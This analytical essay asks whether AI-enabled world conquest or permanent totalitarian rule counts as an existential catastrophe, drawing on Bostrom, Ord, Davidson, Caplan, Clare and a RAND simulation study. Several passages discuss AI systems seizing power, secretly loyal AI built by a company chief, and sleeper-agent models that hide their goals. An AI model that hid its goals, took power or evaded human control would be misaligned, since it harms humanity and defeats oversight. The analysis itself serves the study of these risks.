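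Most people who call conquest an existential catastrophe have in mind permanent totalitarian rule, the case Torres described in August. Such rule is the clearest example of what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia. The report *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists "expansionist stable totalitarianism" and an unusually destructive war as the two fairly direct ways that people could use AI to produce an outcome at least as bad as extinction.

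People could reasonably disagree about how bad even a worldwide North Korea would be. North Koreans fall in love, raise children and tell jokes, so someone might value it at 0.2, which is less bad than extinction, at 0. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters most might put it far below 0. But both would count it as an existential catastrophe if losing half of the future's value is enough.

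The hardest case to classify is a conquest that kills most of the conquered. Suppose only 100 million people survive, nearly all of them from the conquering nation. If the population then grows by 1 percent a year, it will return to eight billion in about 440 years. If the survivors' descendants live well and govern themselves, humanity may have lost very little of its long-term potential. By Bostrom's definition, the killing of almost 99 percent of humanity would then be a global but endurable harm, a category that also includes the thinning of the ozone layer.

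Many people would take this as proof that the definition is flawed. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide already fits Bostrom's definition, because the people who commit it want to change the human condition permanently, "removing some ways of being human from the earth". The chapter draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that totalitarian ideologies aim to transform human nature.

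This objection is right that a people's way of life is part of what humanity could have become, and that nobody can bring it back. It is less convincing as a claim about every genocide, because humanity has survived many of them with most of its possible futures still open, and Bostrom already counts genocide as terminal for its victims. But when the victims are nearly everyone, it seems perverse to judge the outcome mainly by how well the killers' descendants are doing. Anyone who agrees has a good reason to reject definitions based only on the total value of the future.

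### What "near-existential" could mean

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a second example, in which a totalitarian regime controls the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. It isn't clear whether this counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent loss. Excluding it seems wrong, because we have almost the same reasons to prevent this takeover as a permanent one. But if we include it and humanity does escape, we will have called a loss permanent when it wasn't.

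Cotton-Barratt and Ord solve this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's *expected* value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe when it happens, even if people later overthrow the regime. If they instead lose their slight chance of escape, that is a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the remaining value.

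With this definition, "near-existential" can have a fairly precise meaning. Let q be the chance that humanity eventually escapes, and let r be the value of the future if it never does. Suppose that escape restores everything, so that the future is worth 1 again. After the takeover, the future is worth q + (1 − q)r on average, so the fraction lost is

1 − q − (1 − q)r = (1 − q)(1 − r).

If r is 0.1 and escape is impossible, the loss is 90 percent. With a 30 percent chance of escape it is 63 percent, and with a 60 percent chance it is 36 percent. Using the two thresholds Greaves suggests, we could call a takeover near-existential if it destroys at least 50 but less than 90 percent of the future's expected value. A takeover could be near-existential rather than existential because people might overthrow the regime, or because life under it would still be worth something.

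This may not be what Torres meant in February. The phrase "depending on the long-term consequences" suggests that the takeover might or might not turn out to be existential, and that nobody could know yet. That is a reasonable claim, but "possibly existential" would express it better. Even when "near-existential" is defined precisely, it leaves out the most useful information, which is the chance of escape. "A takeover with a 30 percent chance of escape" is more informative and doesn't depend on where we draw two arbitrary lines.

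Defining catastrophe by what people expect also creates a puzzle, which Greaves illustrates with an example called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it within a lifetime. The dictators have AI that makes an overthrow impossible, but only their inner circle knows. If the public found out, it would expect a much worse future, so on a simple reading of the definition, the discovery would itself be an existential catastrophe, even though the dictatorship was already permanent.

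Greaves would rather count only the takeover. One way to do this is to ask what an event would cause, instead of what it would be evidence for. Discovering that a dictatorship is permanent is strong evidence of a terrible future but doesn't cause it. We also have to use the probabilities from before the takeover. Otherwise a takeover everyone has known about for years would no longer count as a catastrophe, because people already expect its effects.

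### Who decides what a dystopia is

The badness test requires a judgment about what makes a society good. In August, Torres wrote that imposing Islamic law on the whole world would be an existential catastrophe because it would destroy democracy, free speech and open scientific inquiry. Torres said something similar about a state run by Christian dominionists. Many secular readers will agree, but supporters of these movements would see the same outcome as a triumph.

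Cremer and Kemp object to defining existential risk by lost value because of disagreements like this. Under Bostrom's original definition, they write in *Democratising Risk*, a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree.

Cremer and Kemp also find the definitions too vague for a rigorous risk assessment, because it is unclear how severe the loss has to be and how likely it has to be to last forever. Ord hopes to avoid some of these disputes by making humanity safe first and then leaving it to decide what its potential is in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't wait that long, because we have to know which futures are dystopias to make humanity safe from them.

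They suggest studying three things separately: the risk of extinction, the ethics of extinction, and what they call "existential ethics", the study of which kinds of society are good. Researchers could then estimate the chance that a war kills everyone without first agreeing on what an ideal future looks like. Journalists often mistakenly report Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe, which includes dystopia and collapse, as the chance of extinction. Separating the subjects would also prevent this mistake.

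The separation would make research clearer, but policymakers still have to consider both kinds of risk. A government that worried only about extinction might put everyone under constant surveillance to catch anyone building a doomsday weapon. Cremer and Kemp themselves warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Comparing these dangers requires a judgment about how bad life under that state would be, even if researchers study that question separately.

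Cremer and Kemp propose starting with dystopias that would be bad under most theories of value. Permanent totalitarian rule is a strong candidate. A religious believer, a liberal and a utilitarian might each see some version of it as a disaster, because it could permanently suppress what each cares about. The proposal is much less useful for judging a mild hegemony, which would be bad under some theories and good under others.

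Asking the people who live under the regime may not settle whether its conquest was an existential catastrophe. According to the EA Forum, Ord distinguishes between dystopias that nobody wants, those that only some people want and enforce on everyone else, and those that most people want. Conquest would normally produce an enforced dystopia. But a state that controlled every school for several generations might persuade nearly everyone to support it, and a vote would then show a happy population.

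A conquest could also leave behind laws that everyone hated, and these could last after the conquerors had died if every official enforced them out of fear of the others. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone in it hates the system, but they all keep obeying because the others would kill the first person to stop.

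### Human takeover and AI takeover

How bad permanent rule would be also depends on who rules. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a person or small group using AI to seize the world with an AI system seizing it for itself. Most researchers who worry about AI had concentrated on the second possibility. Davidson, who works at the research group Forethought, tentatively concluded that a human takeover would be worse, though Forethought describes the note as rough.

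Davidson expects an average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than an average person, because the two get their values differently. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, and people still often benefit from them. AI companies train their systems to be helpful and honest, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members.

But an average person wouldn't seize the world, so we have to compare the kind of person who would with the kind of AI that would. Davidson thinks that people who seize power are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and that some are sadistic or vengeful. An AI that seizes power is also likely to be worse than average, because its training must have failed in some way. The training might have failed only to make it accept human control, though, and still have given it fairly good values. Such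 an AI could rule without permission but treat people well.

Davidson mentions several reasons to doubt this conclusion. We know roughly what people want, such as love, games and friendship, while an AI's goals could be much stranger. Companies also increasingly train AI systems on tasks that a computer grades automatically, such as writing software. This training rewards success, and a system shaped mostly by it might fill the future with things that have no value to people.

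Power might also make a human ruler kinder. Many bad people hurt others because they gain from it, and a ruler who already owned everything would have less to gain. The best reason to think that most rulers would use abundance tolerably well is that kindness could cost them very little. The world economy now produces roughly $15,000 per person per year. If AI made it 100 times larger, a ruler could give everyone today's average income by giving away 1 percent of it.

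But abundance makes cruelty just as easy. A ruler who only wants palaces has no reason to torture anyone, while one who thinks that heretics or traitors deserve to suffer could punish them on an enormous scale. People who worry about sadism and ideological fanaticism fear this most, and they can fear it even if they think such rulers are rare. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the ruler is tolerable and the future is worth 0.5, and a 10 percent chance that he is so cruel that the future is worth −5. On average, the future is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.05, slightly worse than extinction.

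One commenter on Davidson's LessWrong post *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause extinction. The commenter argued that almost no competent person wants everyone dead, but an AI system that seizes power is not acting as its designers intended, and many of the goals it might have would lead to human extinction as a side effect.

Another commenter answered that no person has ever had enough power for us to know this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, which gave him practical reasons to treat some of them well. The commenter thought that if Hitler could have replaced anyone with a machine he preferred, he might well have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. Any survivors would have had so little power that the outcome would hardly be better than extinction.

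The first commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that things can still improve as long as people are alive, and that extinction ends that possibility forever. The commenter also argued that, beyond food and safety, people mostly want something from other people, whether love or terrified obedience. The reply was that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human, so a ruler might not miss people at all.

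Rulers have needed people to farm, fight and build, which is one reason even a murderous state would not want to kill everyone. If machines did all this work, a ruler would need no one to stay alive except himself and the people he cared about. His wish to survive would still stop him from wiping out humanity completely, but it would no longer protect most people. Their protection would have to come from his desire for company, admiration or subjects, and the commenters disagreed about whether he would want these from human beings.

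Other replies said the answer depends on how hard it is to give AI systems good values. If it is easy, an AI that seizes power is probably fairly decent, and Davidson may be right. If it is hard, the AI's goals will be close to random, and even a bad human ruler is probably better. One commenter pointed out that a human ruler would grow old and die, but another replied that a ruler with very advanced AI might not.

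Human and AI takeovers may not be very different. A person who took over the world with AI would rely on it to watch, advise and fight. If that AI had hidden goals, the human takeover might later become an AI takeover. I would therefore not put much weight on Davidson's ranking, but the comparison does give reason to doubt that a human ruler would share most people's values.

### Whether it matters which state wins

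People who think their country must win a race for AI usually think it would matter a great deal who conquered the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay ahead in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and gave several reasons to fear a victory by the Chinese Communist Party. They include the tens of millions of people who died under Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs, and a leader who can stay in office for life.

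But Aschenbrenner writes that he supports freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", so his case doesn't depend on American values being superior. A free society can experiment, notice its mistakes and correct them. This is a strong argument against any permanent ruler, even a well-meaning one. If a kindly world government had fixed its laws forever in 1700, slavery might still be legal today.

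The same argument applies to the United States. Aschenbrenner says anyone with this much power would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition and impose a permanent plan on humanity. He hopes that America's tradition of letting people disagree would prevent this. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive winning the AI race.

A democracy that conquered the world would also have to decide whether the conquered could vote. If the United States did it, Americans would be about 4 percent of the population. If everyone could vote, Americans would soon lose control of the government. If only Americans could, the other 96 percent would live under rulers they couldn't remove, even if American elections were fair. Britain ruled India in a similar way. By 1928 nearly all British adults could vote, while their government ruled more than 300 million people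 in India who had no say in British elections.

A victorious China would give even fewer people a say, because its own citizens, about 17 percent of humanity, can't vote their government out either. A democracy also has newspapers, courts and opposition parties that may oppose an empire. These advantages don't guarantee that the empire ends, and autocracies sometimes give up empires too. Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union let the countries of Eastern Europe leave its control in 1989. In both cases the empire was expensive and had powerful rivals, but a state that ruled the whole world would have no rivals.

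Suppose that permanent rule by either state would leave the future with 20 percent of its value, and that nothing is lost if the state eventually gives up its power. If a democracy has a 40 percent chance of giving up power, the expected loss from its conquest is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. If an autocracy has a 10 percent chance, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, only the autocracy's victory would count as an existential catastrophe. But these numbers are invented, and patriots on each side would give their own state the better odds. Even if the numbers were right, the democracy's conquest would destroy almost half of the future's expected value.

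Whether conquest would be an existential catastrophe depends mostly on how the winner uses its power, and its constitution at home is only weak evidence of that. Its rule isn't permanent if it lets the people it has conquered vote and leaves when they vote it out. A democracy that doesn't allow this leaves them no freer than an autocracy would.

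## Whether one state could conquer the world and keep it

No state has come close to ruling the world. The Mongols ruled about 30 percent of its people at their height and the British Empire about 25 percent, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the researcher Stephen Clare for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Communist governments ruled about a third of humanity in the mid-1980s, but they were not one state, and the two largest, the Soviet Union and China, had fought each other on their border in 1969. Hardly any government has tried to conquer a large territory in the last fifty years, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that it can still happen.

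A ruler who conquered the world would then have to keep it. Clare uses "stable totalitarianism" to mean total rule that lasts many centuries or forever. No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century.

### What has ended total rule

| Regime | Years in power | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge in Cambodia (1975–79) | 4 | Foreign invasion |
| Nazi Germany (1933–45) | 12 | Defeat in war |
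| Fascist Italy (1922–43) | 21 | Defeat in war |
| China under Mao (1949–76) | 27 | Mao died and his successors loosened control |
| Soviet Union (1917–91) | 74 | A new leader's reforms, then collapse |
| North Korea (since 1948) | 78 | Still in power |

(Clare gives the Soviet regime 79 years, which seems to be a slip.)

Clare groups the causes into competition from other states, resistance at home, and the "succession problem", in which a regime softens or collapses after a harsh leader dies or steps down. Six regimes are too few to give a reliable failure rate. But foreign armies ended the three that fell soonest, and a state that ruled the world would face no foreign armies. The other three lasted 27, 74 and at least 78 years. The short life of Nazi Germany is therefore weak evidence of how long a victorious one would have lasted.

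### Succession and the outside world

Writing on the website Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or have only been unlucky, and argued that their survival depends on succession. To last, a regime has to keep finding leaders who believe in it as much as the founder did. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

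A totalitarian regime could try raising its future leaders in isolation, so that they never learned anything that might make them doubt. But leaders who knew nothing about other countries would let the regime fall dangerously behind its rivals. So it has to let its future leaders see how people live elsewhere, and some of them lose faith. Caplan calls this the "totalitarian dilemma". A world government wouldn't face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to keep up with and no freer country for its officials to envy. Caplan concludes that the greatest dangers are political movement toward world government and technology that solves the problem of succession.

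North Korea doesn't fit this argument well. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and kept his family's system anyway, perhaps because he was going to inherit the country. North Korea has also fallen far behind South Korea without collapsing. Contact with the outside world doesn't always weaken a successor's loyalty, and a state with nuclear weapons can apparently survive being poor for a long time.

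Succession is still a serious obstacle over longer periods. Suppose each ruler reigns for 25 years and each new one has a 10 percent chance of dismantling the system. A thousand years contains 40 successions, so the chance that the system survives them all is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent. If the regime cuts the risk to 1 percent per succession, its chance of lasting a thousand years rises to 67 percent. But to have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to cut the risk to about 1 in 58,000, and no human institution chooses its leaders nearly that reliably.

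Caplan's other danger, world government, is harder to assess. One reader of the Econlib post replied that a world government would make life harder for a would-be dictator, who would have no foreign enemy to blame and no large army to win over. This is partly right, but Stalin and Mao found plenty of supposed enemies to blame at home. As the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out, people harmed by a world government's policies also couldn't "vote with their feet" by fleeing to another country.

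In a later post on Econlib, Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could lead countries to unite under one government, which then turns totalitarian. He wrote that those who want the world to unite against such threats should consider "that unification itself is the greater threat". This is a good reason to be careful about how much power any global institution has, but a weaker argument against narrow agreements, such as a treaty that lets inspectors into laboratories, because inspectors don't command armies or collect taxes. 80,000 Hours thinks the world may need stronger institutions to manage catastrophic risks, but is unsure how to weigh this against the danger that a tyrant captures them.

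### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Even a dictator needs other people to fight, spy, keep records and grow food. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, about one for every 180. At that ratio, a world government would need about 45 million secret police, and would have to worry about whether they were all loyal.

AI could do much of this work instead. Clare's profile mentions surveillance that finds resistance movements before they can organize, lie detectors that expose conspirators, and autonomous weapons that put a whole army under one person's control. Encryption and cheap communication make it easier to organize resistance, but a government that controls the networks and owns most of the computers would probably benefit more from technology than its opponents would.

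Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The simplest way is to replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader. A head of state might insist, amid tensions with a rival country, that new military robots follow orders from the commander-in-chief. If nobody has settled how the robots should handle illegal orders, they might help the leader stage a coup. Strikes and civil disobedience would then achieve little, because machines could do the strikers' jobs. The leader could eventually replace even the humans who supported the coup.

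The head of an AI company could also do it secretly. The chief executive could replace the company's engineers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until some of the systems were running military equipment. No other human would have to know. Researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their true goals until they get a chance to act on them, though only as demonstrations.

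A few executives or officials might also have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to design weapons, hack the army's robots or plan an ordinary coup. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

AI soldiers would also be less likely than human soldiers to make decisions independently of one another. Suppose a coup needs 200 soldiers, each has a 1 percent chance of refusing, and one public refusal is enough to start a mutiny. If the soldiers decide independently, there is only a 13 percent chance that none of them refuses (0.99^200). But 200 copies of the same AI system would probably all make the same decision. If they do, and the system has a 1 percent chance of refusing, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them refuses. This uniformity could also protect a country, because if its engineers have trained the system well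 enough to reject illegal orders, the whole army will reject them.

This is why Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends checking AI systems for secret loyalties and training them to follow the law. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to a takeover. The safeguards are also designed for democracies, and a dictator who already controls the army has good reason to want AI soldiers that can't refuse orders.

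A coup in one country would not by itself give anyone control of the world. But if rapid progress in AI gives one country extreme dominance over all others, whoever seizes power there could end up controlling the others too.

### Preserving a ruler's goals

Even a ruler with a perfectly obedient army will get old. Kim Il Sung, the founder of North Korea, paid for research into longer life and received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the longtime president of Kazakhstan, spent millions on similar research, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink.

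A ruler might not need a long life if an AI system could carry on the ruler's goals. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether this is feasible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do essentially everything people can. Lock-in means reaching a state of the world that nobody can change afterward, or not for a very long time. The paper argues that AGI would make it possible to perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions.

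Preservation is the easiest part to believe, because computers can compare copies of a file and correct any that differ. Suppose a regime stores its AI system as ten trillion bits (ones and zeros), keeps seven copies, and compares them once a year. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year, the comparison fails only when at least four of the seven copies have the same bit wrong, which has a chance of about 35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ per bit per year. If errors in different copies are independent, the chance of even one uncorrected error in the whole file over a million years is about 1 in 3,000, which is better protection than any constitution or holy book has had.

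Perfect copies also prevent a gradual loss of loyalty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The regime would then have to choose well only once, at the beginning, instead of 40 times in a thousand years as in the succession example.

Engineers would have to make the system pursue exactly the ruler's goals, even in situations the ruler never imagined. If they failed, perfect copying would preserve their mistake. A regime that never changed its methods might eventually meet a problem it couldn't solve, so it would need an AI system able to change its methods without ever changing its goals.

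Some people also doubt that anyone who locks in their goals could compete with those who don't. In a discussion of Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, one reader argued that some actors will find a way to freeze themselves forever, but will lose to others who can still change. This objection is strong as long as there are rivals, but a state that ruled the world could prevent any from emerging. Locking in its rule would therefore be much easier after conquest than before it.

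Rival states might lock in an arrangement without either conquering the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses AI that enforces agreements indefinitely, even if both parties come to regret them. Two dictators could permanently divide the world between them.

Finnveden and colleagues are predicting what will become possible. Nobody can test a claim about trillions of years, and engineers haven't yet shown that they can give an AI system exactly the goals they intend. But a regime wouldn't have to last nearly that long to rule for most of humanity's future. If engineers learn to set an AI's goals exactly, and the regime has no rivals left, it would no longer face the main threats that have ended total rule so far.

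### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Reaching that position is harder. Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Most discussion of how a state might get one is about weapons, but Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers a peaceful route, in which a country's economy might grow until everyone else's hardly mattered.

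At present, a country doesn't grow faster just because it is bigger. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 2 percent a year, it will still be eight times as big in a century. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all the work people do. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output and so allow it to build still more. The bigger its economy, the faster it would grow. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

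Davidson illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. Turning both sides upside down gives

1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt.

So 1/Y falls at the same rate everywhere, and the difference between two countries' values of 1/Y never changes. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40. The difference is 1/40 − 1/60, or 1/120. As the leader's output heads toward infinity, its 1/Y approaches zero, and the rest of the world's approaches 1/120. The rest of the world's output therefore approaches 120, triple its starting level, but its share of total output shrinks toward zero. In Davidson's simplest version of the argument, the leader ends up with more than 99 percent of world output.

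No real economy can grow forever, so the result depends on how much the leader grows before it hits physical limits. A leader that starts with 60 percent of world output reaches 99 percent after growing about 200-fold, while one that starts with 51 percent has to grow about 2,400-fold. A country that starts just ahead could run into those limits while it still has serious rivals.

The leader also has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries can trade with each other and outgrow it together. The United States has about a quarter, and with its allies it has more than half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (This has to mean eightfold relative to everyone else, which would change the ratio of US output to the rest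 of the world's from 25:75 to 200:75.)

Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country whose economy doubled every few weeks would recover quickly, and could also withdraw from trade gradually. But voters might not agree to become poorer, even briefly, so that their government could dominate the world.

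### How fast technology spreads

Davidson takes more seriously the objection that the leader has to discover new technology while everyone else can copy it. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century partly because they could copy existing technology. The Chinese company behind the AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods that American companies had developed. Just by announcing its o1 model, OpenAI made similar systems much easier for others to build. Buyers can also take apart a robot or a chip to see how it works.

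To stop this, the leader's government would have to keep its companies from selling their best products abroad, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson expects those companies to compete fiercely for foreign customers, because most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. American AI systems might, for instance, teach German workers to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and any robots they built, would then be in Germany.

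Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Such an effort would conflict with many American values. It seems more likely if a small group took power in a coup, or if the United States and its allies tried to leave authoritarian countries behind by extending their existing limits on AI chip exports.

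A group of allies could also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone invited to join should worry about being dropped in the next round. A shared ideology might hold the group together, and a single country's government could forbid part of the country from breaking away.

Even a huge economic lead could be temporary, because other countries could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. But before they did, the leader might claim most of the resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have an enormous and possibly permanent advantage. Other countries would have strong reasons to object, and it is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the resources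 in space.

Davidson deliberately leaves out war. A country that outgrew all the others would not yet have conquered them. North Korea produces much less than a thousandth of the world's output, yet its nuclear weapons help deter the United States. Even if one country produced 99 percent of the world's output, the others might be able to destroy its cities. It would have to disarm them or defend itself, and they would have a reason to attack before it could.

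### RAND's simulations

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, uses simulations to study when an early lead in AGI fades and when it grows. The two simulated blocs, a leader and a follower, differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Each gap can widen the others, because better AI spreads through the economy faster, using it teaches developers how to improve it, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and catch-up investment narrow the gaps.

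Nobody knows how strong these effects would be, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen strengths and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs moved back toward equality. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing, but the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years.

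These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities that a country will dominate. The most important number is the rate at which a lead in AI quality grows or shrinks by itself. When this rate is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI faster than the follower can, which is often called an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew the rate evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about 62 percent of the runs before anything else happened.

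The result depends mostly on this choice. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive rate. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with a positive rate reached that gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Someone who thinks a lead in AI will tend to fade should therefore expect extreme dominance to be rare, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion should take the possibility very seriously. AI that speeds up research won't necessarily widen a lead, because rivals with nearly as good AI will speed up their research too.

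Sytsma also tested whether the follower could recover if it acted when the leader was already five times richer. The most effective policy in the simulations was a strong attempt to slow both the leader's research and its hardware construction. This prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12 percent of the cases with one. Acting earlier helped, particularly when there was an intelligence explosion.

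The model leaves out alliances and assumes that the AI works as intended. Sytsma also says that a decisive economic advantage might not be permanent and doesn't mean the leading country can force others to obey. Davidson and Sytsma give reasons to think that one country could become vastly richer than the rest, but neither shows that it could use that wealth to conquer them.

### How likely permanent world rule is

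Several people have put numbers on the danger. Their estimates look very far apart, but they answer different questions.

| Estimate by | What would have to happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A world totalitarian government emerges and lasts at least 1,000 years | The next 1,000 years | 5% |
| Clare, first version | A totalitarian state gains a decisive edge from AI and keeps power forever | No date | About 1 in 30,000 |
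| Clare, revised | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule | Roughly the next century | 0.3% |
| Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controls a significant part of the future and causes suffering on an astronomical scale | No date | Perhaps more than 1% |

When 80,000 Hours (2024) first published its profile in June, Clare multiplied three guesses: a 10 percent chance that somebody invents an AI system that gives its owner a decisive edge, a 3 percent chance that the inventor is or becomes a totalitarian state, and a 1 percent chance that this state stays in power forever. The result was 0.003 percent. Readers thought this was far too low. One asked why the state had to be totalitarian at the start, when a democracy or even a company might get the technology and turn totalitarian later.

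The revised version of 80,000 Hours' profile gives a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that a leader or group tries to use it that way, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplied together, these give about 0.3 percent, roughly 100 times the first estimate. No new evidence that would justify so large an increase appeared in between. The estimate rose because the middle step now covers any leader or group and the other two guesses are higher. Doubling all three revised guesses would raise the result to 2.5 percent, and halving them would lower it to 0.04 percent. The calculation is useful for showing what the answer depends on, but the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

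Caplan's 5 percent is the risk over a thousand years, or about 0.5 percent per century if the risk is the same in every century. That is close to Clare's revised figure. Caplan also counts a regime that falls after a thousand years, while Clare has in mind one that might never fall.

Caplan put the probability of a totalitarian world government at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries didn't fall during the next thousand years, and 25 percent if it fell to one. The first figure is low almost by definition, since a world government that absorbed other countries would reduce their number. The second is more informative. If a totalitarian world government requires all countries to become one, then the 25 percent figure and Caplan's overall estimate of 5 percent imply about a one-in-five chance that they do. Anyone who thinks unification is much less likely than that would have reason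 to lower the overall estimate accordingly.

Clare's last step combines winning a decisive advantage with keeping power afterward. Suppose the 5 percent in the revised profile is a 10 percent chance of winning multiplied by a 50 percent chance of then keeping power. If Finnveden and colleagues are right that AI would make rule very durable, the second number might be close to 100 percent, but the overall risk would only double, to about 0.6 percent. Most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone can defeat or disarm the rest of the world.

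The researcher David Althaus objected that a regime doesn't have to rule everyone to do permanent harm. Autocracies produce perhaps 20 to 25 percent of the world's output. If they never reformed and kept that share, they would control about the same fraction of humanity's future. Althaus agreed that control of all or most of the future is very unlikely, but thought that permanent control of a significant part was much more likely. His view and Clare's are closer than their estimates, because Clare's profile also describes a future in which one large country falls under permanent totalitarian rule, and says this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

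A smaller catastrophe can matter more than a larger one if it is more likely. A 0.3 percent chance of losing the entire future reduces its expected value by 0.3 percent. A 5 percent chance of losing a fifth of that value would reduce it by 1 percent.

Clare expects other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower, because its rise would be bad for all of them. Althaus was less sure, since autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do now. Another commenter replied that today's group shares no ideology and could easily split, as the victors of that war did once they had beaten Germany. Althaus answered that a shared hatred of Western democracy might keep the group together.

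A dictatorship might not need allies, though, if it only wanted to keep the country it already had. Nuclear weapons could deter an invasion, and AI could watch its people and keep the regime running after its leader died. It could then leave its neighbors alone and expect them to do the same. Their governments might hate what it did to its own people, but they would also want to survive, and attacking it could start a nuclear war.
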